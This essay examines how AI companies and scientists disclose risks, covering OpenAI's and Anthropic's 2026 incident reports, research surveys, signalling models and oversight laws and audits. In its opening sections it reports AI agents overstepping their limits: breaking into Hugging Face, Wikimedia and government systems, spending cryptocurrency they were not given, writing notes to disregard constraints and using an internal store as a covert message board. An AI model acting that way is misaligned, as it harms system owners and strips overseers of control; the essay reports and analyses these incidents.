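On 17 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting incidents, along with six cases. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October its disclosures page listed 19 cases. Most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

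Several of these cases are evidence against the cynical view, because only OpenAI could have revealed them. During one training run, a model wrote notes on 27 occasions telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. In another case, agents used one of the company's internal software stores as a message board. In October OpenAI added a case in which a model had spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. It also reported an incident from 6 October within about ten days.

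OpenAI began publishing incidents after outsiders had embarrassed it. The framework is voluntary, so the company can still conceal whatever it likes, and nobody outside it knows how many cases it has left out. It may have started publishing minor incidents partly to make serious ones seem routine, though the October batch included two that it rated "critical".

OpenAI has less control over what gets disclosed when its agents enter other people's systems, because the owners have records too. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that outside researchers traced suspicious activity on Hugging Face back to May, nearly two months before the break-in. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that it had searched its own sites and found unapproved edits by agents it believed were OpenAI's, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia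 Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The foundation might not have searched if the earlier incidents had stayed secret.

Before September, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim had already detected, but not the wiki, which nobody else had yet noticed. This fits a weaker version of the second section's prediction about traceable harms.

### Anthropic's reviews of its own models

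Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had ignored signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

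This verdict was unflattering, and Anthropic could have blamed only the configuration error. It also found that the models had not tried to conceal anything in these four cases, which helps the company and which outsiders could not check without its records. The owners of the affected systems could have reported the break-ins, as British government testers did with a separate case, but the owners could not have seen the models' written reasoning. Anthropic's first disclosure came shortly after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. That admission may have prompted Anthropic to search its records, or Anthropic may have expected less criticism once a competitor had admitted something similar.

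Anthropic was slower, or more careful, in disclosing incidents that affected US government websites. Amodei met President Trump in late September and did not mention them. The company told officials on Thursday 8 October and published a blog post the following evening. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes one official's complaint that "they were hiding the ball". Anthropic says that it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. The dates are consistent with both accounts, because Anthropic decides when its reviews are complete.

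The company was also a few weeks from selling shares to the public. Curi reports that regulators have noticed Anthropic and OpenAI often publish bad news on Friday nights, when few people are paying attention. The regulators can't tell whether the companies do this deliberately or because their staff are inexperienced.

### Pressure to sound reassuring

American public opinion gives AI companies a reason to worry about their image. In June 2026, 52 percent of adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Only 9 percent were more excited than concerned (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned rose from 39 to 55 percent in two years.

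Some executives think the industry has made itself unpopular by talking about catastrophe. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay about the benefits of AI that summer and was surprised that the discussion among its developers was "so filled with doom". Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, treats the essay as part of an effort to solve the industry's problems with better messaging. The Italian newspaper Il Post had noticed a more optimistic tone in June. But the change was not uniform, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings in September as increasingly urgent.

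Pew's figures give little support to Zuckerberg's diagnosis. Nearly all the increase in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's early success and the first prominent warnings of extinction. The overall figure has barely moved since, despite three more years of warnings. People also have more ordinary worries. In the 2026 survey, 71 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Axios' *AI optimism collides with public fear* (2026) lists children, electricity bills and livelihoods as Americans' main concerns. Executives would not address any of these by no longer mentioning extinction. Pew's 2026 survey ended before the Hugging Face break-in became public, so it does not measure how people reacted to that summer's incidents.

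Politicians have also asked executives to say less. In October, lawmakers and staff from both parties told Curi that AI leaders had become a political liability, partly because they alternated between promising prosperity and predicting doom. Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Senator John Curtis said the industry was "tripping over their own shoelaces" trying to persuade the public of AI's value.

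In the same month, officials were angry with Anthropic for telling them too little about its incidents. A company could satisfy both complaints by publishing fewer predictions and more reports of what its models have done. But the company decides how much of each to publish, and if it mainly wanted to avoid criticism, it would publish less of both.

The suspicion that warnings are advertising also discourages companies from publicizing them. OpenAI once had to take an internal model offline because of serious misbehavior, and it wrote a candid report about the incident. According to Mowshowitz, the company kept the report off its official account because it worried that people would see it as self-promotional hype. He thought it was crazy that a company had to worry about this, but he found the concern plausible and thought the decision was good.

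## What surveys and experiments show about scientists' caution and public trust

OpenAI feared that people would mistake a candid report for hype. That fear may have been peculiar to the company, or it may be common among people who warn about their own work. Letters, interviews and leaked emails cannot show which, because they record what a few people thought at particular moments. To look for general patterns, social scientists have compared old forecasts with outcomes and surveyed researchers and the public.

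### Climate forecasts and what happened

Critics often accuse climate scientists of exaggerating to win attention and funding. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) checks this accusation against studies that compared earlier forecasts with later measurements. Most of the forecasts came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

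In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer sea ice in the Arctic shrank much faster than in any model the IPCC assessed for its 2007 report. Temperatures rose roughly as projected. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming and more sea-level rise than occurred, but later errors were mostly underestimates.

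Brysse and colleagues called this pattern "erring on the side of least drama". They think it arises because scientific culture values restraint, which leads scientists to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. Concern for reputation strengthens the habit, because scientists who seem emotional or sensational lose their colleagues' respect. The wish to look objective may therefore bias their work.

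Scientists can also be attacked publicly for predicting harm that doesn't occur. In January 1992 NASA scientists measured high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open there that spring. The science was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* called the warning "the cry of the apocalyptic", and a scientist at another government agency implied that it was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell". An ozone hole did open over the Arctic in 2011. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case of environmentalists attacking scientists for not being dramatic enough.

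The harm that a warning does to the field, w in the second section's model, should therefore include the risk of a false alarm. This makes w largest when the danger is least certain, which is also when an early warning might be most useful.

Two ozone scientists gave Brysse more direct evidence. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the hole over Antarctica, said in 2009 that scientists' best guesses about some climate scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". Brysse and colleagues took him to mean that scientists were protecting their own credibility or that of the assessment process. Neil Harris, who had contributed to two IPCC reports, thought each report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. He thought this was partly because the fossil fuel industry had attacked Ben Santer, the lead author of the 1995 chapter that attributed global warming to human activity.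 If both men are right, some scientists privately expected worse than they published. But both were describing a whole community's behaviour from memory, and nobody has compared the private estimates with the published ones.

Some of the caution has a more innocent explanation. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, but left out any acceleration in the flow of ice from Antarctica and Greenland. Several scientists soon published higher estimates, up to two metres. The IPCC had stated the omission, and some of the scientists who wrote its report told interviewers that they had made the best judgment they could at the time. The existing models of ice flow had just proved unreliable, and other scientists had not yet reviewed the alternatives. Still, the IPCC could have presented its range as a probable minimum, which would have been just as faithful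 to the evidence and more alarming.

Counting the low forecasts also overstates the evidence for a general bias. The reviews that Brysse and colleagues relied on used much of the same data, and the errors were not independent, since underestimating ice loss also meant underestimating sea level rise. A single gap in scientists' knowledge could produce several low forecasts without anyone holding back.

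Brysse and colleagues doubted that political attacks were the main cause of this caution, because the IPCC is international and the pattern began before many of the attacks. They pointed out that many geologists in the 1980s resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too sensational, even though no industry or politician had a stake in the dispute. This example supports the claim that scientists dislike drama, but it weakens the case that they are guarding their field. If they play down catastrophes that happened 66 million years ago, they may play down future ones out of habit rather than concern for funding.

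### The risks that worried nanoscientists more

In most earlier controversies over new technologies, including nuclear power and genetically modified food, scientists saw less risk than the public did. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues found a partial exception for nanotechnology in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (2007). That summer they surveyed 1,015 American adults by telephone and mailed a questionnaire to about 1,000 of the country's most cited nanotechnology researchers, 363 of whom replied. The response rates were 31 percent for the public and 40 percent for the scientists.

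The scientists expected more benefits than the public did and worried less about five of the survey's seven risks: loss of privacy, terrorism, an arms race, unemployment and self-replicating robots. They worried more about the other two, pollution and new health problems. More than 30 percent of them thought nanotechnology might endanger health, compared with 20 percent of the public, according to Patheos' *Nanotech* (2007). Both groups worried least about self-replicating robots, which only about one in ten members of the public and one in twenty researchers considered a risk, according to a summary from the National Science Foundation (NSF). These figures don't show whether Smalley's campaign had reduced that fear or whether few people had held it in the first place.

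The scientists worried more about the safety of the materials themselves than about how terrorists or armies might use nanotechnology, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from people protecting the field's reputation. Scheufele explained that they were not reporting known problems but saying "we don't know. The research hasn't been done." They had a professional interest in that answer, because the research would need grants, but an honest toxicologist would have said the same in 2007. The public had heard much less about the question.

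The survey shows what established researchers believed, but not how many would have said it to a journalist, since one scientist's answer to a university's questionnaire, unlike a public warning, cannot hurt the field. It also excluded graduate students, mainly because they were hard to trace, and so missed the people who, according to the model in the second section, keep quiet most often.

Businesses had more to fear from the word "nanotechnology". After an environmental group asked the government to regulate products containing silver nanoparticles, Amazon and the retailer Sharper Image removed the word from their descriptions of these products. Scheufele and colleagues report that the public hardly noticed. Removing the word protected the retailers from the technology's reputation but did not make the products, such as food containers, any safer.

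### Two surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted one of the two largest surveys of AI researchers in 2023, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that on one version of the question, answered by 1,321 people, the median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

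In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 to name their single biggest worry. About 3 percent named extinction or a similar catastrophe, and another 4 percent named the problem of aligning or controlling AI. Far more mentioned malicious use, misuse, misinformation or jobs.

Both results can be true of the same people. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Asking for the probability of extinction makes every respondent consider it, while asking for their biggest worry leaves out all their other concerns. Neither survey supports the idea that most researchers secretly expect disaster, or that hardly any take the risk seriously.

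Each survey also has a sponsor or authors with a point of view. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI researchers complained about the wording of the 2023 survey and that AI Impacts, which ran it, received funding from groups worried about extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate about AI, and they presented the 3 percent as a corrective to speculation about the distant future. A critic who discounts one survey because of its authors' views should discount the other too.

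A survey's results may depend more on who answers than on who asks. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and reported a response rate of 7.6 percent, but they analysed answers from about 4 percent of those invited. More than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organizations, so the survey provides little information about the companies that build the most advanced systems.

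*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an older survey whose researchers suspected that people who thought human-level AI unlikely would not bother to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, had called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". To test their suspicion, the researchers wrote personally to 28 people who had not answered and pressed them to do so. Three did, and all three expected human-level AI earlier than the average respondent in their group. This is the opposite of what the researchers had feared, but three people are too few to settle the question.

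More recent studies often survey people chosen for their interest in risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in the harms of AI, 79 percent of whom completed all three rounds of questions. The high completion rate makes the answers a more reliable record of what those experts think, but people who study harms may have chosen that work because they were already worried.

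### Blaming the users, and keeping quiet

O'Donovan and colleagues found some signs of the field-protective motive. Nearly a quarter of the answers concerned what other people might do with AI, such as misusing it or trusting it blindly. Smaller numbers of respondents blamed the technology or its makers, mentioning hype, the pursuit of profit or the concentration of power. The authors saw in this the familiar view that a technology and its creators are neutral and only its uses cause trouble. The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons was similar, in that its signatories wanted limits on armies but did not ask for any on their own research.

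But two thirds of the same researchers thought that AI's creators should answer for what their systems do, which is hard to explain as an attempt to shift blame. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, also reports that they thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits, and that researchers tended to think the public lacked knowledge. A researcher can favour a debate about risk and still expect it to consist mainly of experts correcting the public's mistakes.

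Researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. About 2 percent of those in universities and research organizations named damage to the environment as their main worry, and almost nobody in companies did. These differences could arise because researchers are loyal to their employers, or because people who are untroubled by AI are more likely to take jobs building it. A survey taken once cannot show whether researchers formed their opinions before or after they took the job.

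These questions still do not measure how many researchers hold back. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who want to report problems, has questioned employees of leading AI companies. Most did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a paper that argues for new legal protections, cites anonymous surveys in which employees said they feared retaliation. Groups that support whistleblowers have reason to look for fear, and the employees most likely to answer their surveys are probably those who have already thought about speaking out.

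About half of the employees in the initiative's survey also doubted that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. This suggests that uncertainty, as well as fear and loyalty, may keep employees silent. An employee who is unsure whether a test result is dangerous may say nothing about it, just as the IPCC left out the ice it could not model.

None of these surveys compared scientists' private estimates of a risk with what the same scientists told the public, so they can't isolate the effect of wanting to protect a field on what scientists say. Scientists in the middle of a real dispute would have little reason to take part in a study that made this comparison.

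### Admitting uncertainty

Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015) note in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy* that defenders of scientific reticence argue it protects credibility. If these defenders are right, scientists who admit doubts lose some of the trust they need when they have something important to say.

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested part of this in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw the same central figure for their topic. One group saw only that figure, a second also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed, and a third read that the figure was somewhat uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

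The readers then rated their trust in the report's writers from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 4.55 among those who had read only the figure, 4.58 among those who had also seen a range, and 4.19 among those who had read the verbal warning. The range made readers less certain of the figure but did not lower their trust in the writers.

The results were similar when the researchers pooled their four online experiments. Psychologists often express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, and usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one. A range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in its source by 0.21. Vague words may have lowered trust more because readers could not tell how wrong the number might be.

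One of the experiments used figures on migration to Britain, a subject people hold strong opinions about. Participants who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else. In the last experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a real article about a rise in unemployment to 3.9 percent. Adding that the true rate was between 3.7 and 4.1 percent had no measurable effect on their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

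This evidence suggests that a scientist with a rough estimate should publish it with a range instead of a general caution. Lipsitch and Galvani did something like this when they calculated the chance of a laboratory infection. If the experiments are a guide, Fouchier's reply that he preferred no numbers would have served virologists badly. But the comparison is loose, because the experiments tested candour about the precision of a number, not statements against the speaker's interest. Statisticians do not cause unemployment, so they lose little by admitting that their figure for it might be slightly off. A virologist who admits that an experiment might start a pandemic gives the public a reason to stop the experiment, however honest the virologist seems.

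The experiments also compared people who read about an uncertainty with people who never learned of it. Scientists who conceal a doubt cannot count on it staying hidden. *Proximal Origin* was written by scientists whose doubts became public later, when their messages were released. A fair test would compare the trust lost by admitting a doubt at once with the trust lost when somebody else reveals it. It would also follow people for years instead of questioning them minutes after they read a paragraph.

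### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Critics of extinction warnings fear instead that the public will stop paying attention to the harm AI does now. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes their argument.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about AI threatening humanity, five about present harms such as bias, or five about benefits, while a control group saw none. In the first and third experiments, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and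 third, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not lower the ratings for present harms, and in the first experiment they raised them by 0.18 points. Whichever headlines people saw, they rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and rated present harms as more likely.

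One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in the third experiment, with 4,800 new participants, and the difference did not recur. It was most likely due to chance, though it remains weak evidence that distraction sometimes occurs.

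The experiments are evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that frightening them about one danger makes them worry less about another. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because a respondent can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, while a parliament has to choose which bill to debate and a foundation which project to fund. Repeated coverage over several years could also have effects that five headlines do not.

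A longer and more forceful warning can change people's stated views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a public event at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if nobody impeded its development rose from 50 to 70 percent. They had chosen to attend and were already far more worried than the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The survey had no comparison group and did not ask about present harms, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Hoes and Gilardi's findings.

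People may change their opinion without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Several of the researchers work for organizations that want the public to demand stronger rules for AI, so they had good reason to find out which messages work. If they are right, talking about extinction is a poor way for a researcher to win support for regulation. A researcher who talks about jobs instead may be choosing the more persuasive danger over the one that worries them most.

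## How to judge and correct for a warning from an interested expert

Researchers who warn about whichever danger is most likely to persuade people still know more about it than their listeners do. Listeners waste that knowledge if they ignore the warning, but they will sometimes be misled if they believe all of it. Economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from an expert who has a stake in the outcome.

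### What a biased expert can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which an expert knows the size of a risk and a listener does not. The expert can send any message without penalty, and nobody can check it. The listener then decides how strongly to respond.

*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) works through the simplest version. The true risk, θ, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. A listener who responds with strength a loses (θ − a)², so the listener's best response is to match the risk. The expert loses (θ + b − a)², and so wants a response that is stronger than the risk warrants by b. The expert is biased toward alarm if b is positive and toward reassurance if b is negative.

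Suppose the expert reports an exact number and wants the listener to believe the risk is 0.1 higher than it is (b = 0.1). If the true risk is 0.5 and the listener is trusting, the expert will say 0.6. A listener who expects this subtracts 0.1, so the expert says 0.7. As this continues, the listener soon can't learn anything about the risk from the number.

Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the expert can say only "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high". A listener who believes the message responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. An expert who knows that the risk is 0.2 would like a response of 0.3. That makes the response to "low" too weak by 0.15 and the response to "high" too strong by 0.35. The expert therefore tells the truth, because the two messages don't allow a slight exaggeration.

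The dividing line has to be at 0.3. An expert who sees a risk of 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, 0.15 and 0.65, and so has no reason to prefer either message. If the line were at 0.5, the responses would be 0.25 and 0.75. An expert who saw a risk of 0.45 would then want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, and would say "high" even though the risk was below the line.

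With more messages, the same reasoning applies at every dividing line, and it makes each range wider than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has width x, then N ranges fill the scale when

Nx + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since x must be positive, N messages can be credible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. If the expert is biased toward reassurance, b in this formula is the size of the bias, and the ranges get narrower going up the scale.

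| Bias | Most messages possible | Dividing lines | Listener's average loss, if hearing nothing is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 toward alarm | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 8 |
| 0.1 toward alarm | 2 | 0.3 | 37 |
| 0.1 toward reassurance | 2 | 0.7 | 37 |
| 0.25 or more, either way | 1 (no information) | none | 100 |

An expert who leans toward alarm is tempted to say "high" even when the risk is middling, so the listener has to treat "high" as covering most of the scale but can take "low" almost literally. On a scale from 0 to 1, an expert who leans toward reassurance says "low" for any risk up to 0.7 and "high" only for risks above that. The listener should estimate the risk at 0.85 when this expert says "high", compared with 0.65 when the alarmist says it. A statement against interest therefore deserves extra weight, and a virologist's warning about virology should count for more than a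 campaigner's.

Even the expert with a bias of 0.1 removes nearly two thirds of the listener's expected loss, so an obvious motive is a poor reason to stop listening. Wolitzky also shows that the expert does better when the listener learns more. A field known for spinning the facts therefore hurts itself, because it can't convey a precise message when it has one.

The table shows the best case. Another outcome is always possible, in which the listener ignores experts and the experts, knowing this, say whatever they like. The model also assumes that the listener knows the size and direction of the bias. A listener who guesses the direction wrong will respond to "high" with 0.65 when 0.85 was right, or the reverse.

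One way around an expert's strong bias is to ask for a comparison of risks. A seller who always wants to make a sale can't credibly praise a single product, but can credibly say which of two products is better if he doesn't care which one the customer buys. In an example that Wolitzky takes from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, making this comparison raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a city councillor might learn more by asking biologists which of two experiments is riskier than by asking whether either is safe. This works only if the biologists have no stake in the ranking. Chemists who ranked the risk from nanoparticles above that from grey goo did have a stake, because they stood to receive grants for studying nanoparticles.

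### When silence is bad news

A company may be able to hide a test result but not forge one that outsiders could check. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed this situation, using models in which experts can withhold information but not lie. In Crawford and Sobel's model, experts can lie freely. The economist Navin Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, describes these two approaches as the ends of a continuum. Most scientists are somewhere in between, since lying troubles their consciences and may end their careers.

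Suppose that every company has tested its product, that the scores are spread evenly from 0 (safe) to 1 (dangerous), and that the public knows all this. If every company kept quiet, the public would assume that each had the average score of 0.5, so every company with a lower score would publish. The silent companies would then have scores between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average, so those below 0.75 would publish too. This continues until only companies with the worst score have nothing to gain by publishing, so the public should treat silence as bad news.

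The reasoning fails when listeners don't know whether the expert has any evidence. Suppose that only half of the companies have run the test, outsiders can't tell which, and a company can't prove it has no result. A silent company may then have nothing to report. With these invented numbers, every company that scored above about 0.59 stays silent, and the public treats silence as a score of 0.59, so a company whose product scored 0.95 looks only slightly worse than average. About three in ten silent companies are hiding a bad result, and the other seven are suspected too, although they have no result to hide.

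At first, the public could learn nothing from OpenAI's silence about the German wiki, because nobody outside the company knew there was anything to report. The silence became more informative after Ryan and Casar asked directly about similar cases and, by Ryan's account, OpenAI refused to answer. Medical journals addressed a related problem in 2005, when they began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance, so that readers could see which results were missing. AI companies could list their safety tests before running them, though this would not reveal incidents that happen by accident.

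### Four checks and where they fail

Listeners who can check the evidence, as chemists could with Smalley's claim about enzymes, have little need to consider an expert's motives. But an expert can choose which true findings to show, and some evidence is too dangerous to publish. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but withheld their methods. The public therefore had to rely on a government assessment, which the companies repeated, that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

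When nobody can check a claim, listeners can ask what the speaker gave up to make it. Economists call giving something up for no return "burning money", and Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, studies how doing so lets an expert convey more than talk alone. He also proved that as the maximum an expert can burn approaches zero, the possible outcomes approach those of ordinary talk. Token sacrifices therefore prove little, and it can be hard to tell whether a sacrifice is token, as with Anthropic's training delay. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose most of his family's wealth is much better evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. Listeners who insist on sacrifice will also hear only from people who can bear the loss or are unusually brave.

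Agreement between people with opposed interests is often easier to find. Smalley thought free-living replicators were impossible, and Drexler came to think nobody would have a use for one. A listener could worry less about grey goo without deciding which of them was right about chemistry. In theory, a listener can even force two biased experts to be honest by threatening to respond to conflicting reports with something both would hate, but Wolitzky notes that the assumptions behind this may not be realistic. A parliament can't punish experts for disagreeing. Opponents may also have got their information from the same people, as Sanders did when he cited AI companies' own employees. And rivals can share an interest. Huang and Amodei disagree about talk of catastrophe, but both sell more when people believe AI is powerful.

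A forecaster's record is useful when the forecasts are frequent and the outcomes measurable, as with sea level, but it is little help in judging forecasts of rare catastrophes. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at 10 percent, another puts it at 1 percent, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the decade passes safely, the listener should still give the more alarmed expert a 48 percent chance of having been right. A record on one question, such as the pace of AI progress, is also a poor guide to a forecaster's reliability on another, such as whether people can control AI.

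### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Few members of the public have time for such checks, so governments have tried to change who speaks and who can check what they say. From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. In the mid-1960s, scientists working for the AEC estimated that the worst reactor accident might affect an area the size of Pennsylvania, but the agency did not release their study until 1973.

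Congress abolished the AEC in October 1974. From January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected reactors, while a separate agency took over research and development. The commission later corrected at least one reassuring claim. A study begun under the AEC had compared the chance of dying in a reactor accident with the chance of being killed by a meteorite. After outside reviewers found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979.

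The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. The presidential commission that investigated it, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator. The regulator had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, and their new legal duties did not immediately change how they thought.

Splitting an agency can also replace one bias with its opposite. The public blames a safety regulator for accidents but seldom for power stations that were never built, so the regulator has reason to ask for too much caution. Supporters of nuclear power have made this complaint for decades, and in 2024 Congress told the commission to revise its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the technology's benefits. Virology also has a conflict of interest, since the NIH both funded disputed experiments and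 made the final decision on them under the 2017 rules.

### Investigators, whistleblowers and compulsory reports

In 1974 Congress also took the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, out of the Department of Transportation. The board often has to criticize parts of that department. It can't fine anyone or write rules, but it publishes its findings, and people suing for damages can't use its reports as evidence, so companies have less reason to fight its conclusions. Flying has become far safer since then, although much of that is due to better engines, training and navigation. The board still depends on manufacturers, whose engineers take part in its investigations because they know the aircraft best.

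AI companies led most of the investigations into their own models' break-ins in 2026. An independent board would need access to the models' records and would probably need the companies' engineers to explain them.

Legislators have focused on making companies disclose information. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York passed a law with a 72-hour limit. These rules help with the problem of silence, because a company that reports nothing is either claiming to have had no incident or breaking the law.

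But California defined a critical incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent breaking into a government website and copying some files would probably not count. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, though the state must publish an anonymized summary each year starting in 2027.

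SB 53 protects employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe, but only if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. That leaves out many people who might notice something wrong. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. It would not have helped OpenAI's economists, whose dispute concerned research on jobs and productivity. Legal protection also can't restore colleagues' trust in a whistleblower or make another company hire one. These laws are too new for anyone to know how much employees will disclose because of them.

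### Auditors whom the companies hire

The White House has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an oversight accord. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and send the reports to a committee of independent board members. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

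Mark Zuckerberg said the basic idea was to give the public and customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend" (quoted in The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Audits can produce that confidence by finding faults, which the companies then fix, or by failing to find them.

In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the 31st. They also promised to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a first meeting of each board committee by the same day. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish. Since the standards are internal, a company could choose its auditor and then write the standards for the audit.

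Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, and her suggestion of accredited assessors would probably bring it business. But anyone can check her criticism against a two-page document. She also wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships and submit to outside review, which would burden firms like hers.

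The larger problem is that each company appoints and pays its own auditor. An auditor who reports serious faults may lose the client, and with only six signatories, each client is a large part of the market. Compulsory outside certification of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no discernible effect on emissions or accidents.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays experts can make their reports more accurate. Industrial plants there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just inside the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some plants. These auditors earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might repeat their measurements. They were 80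 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment.

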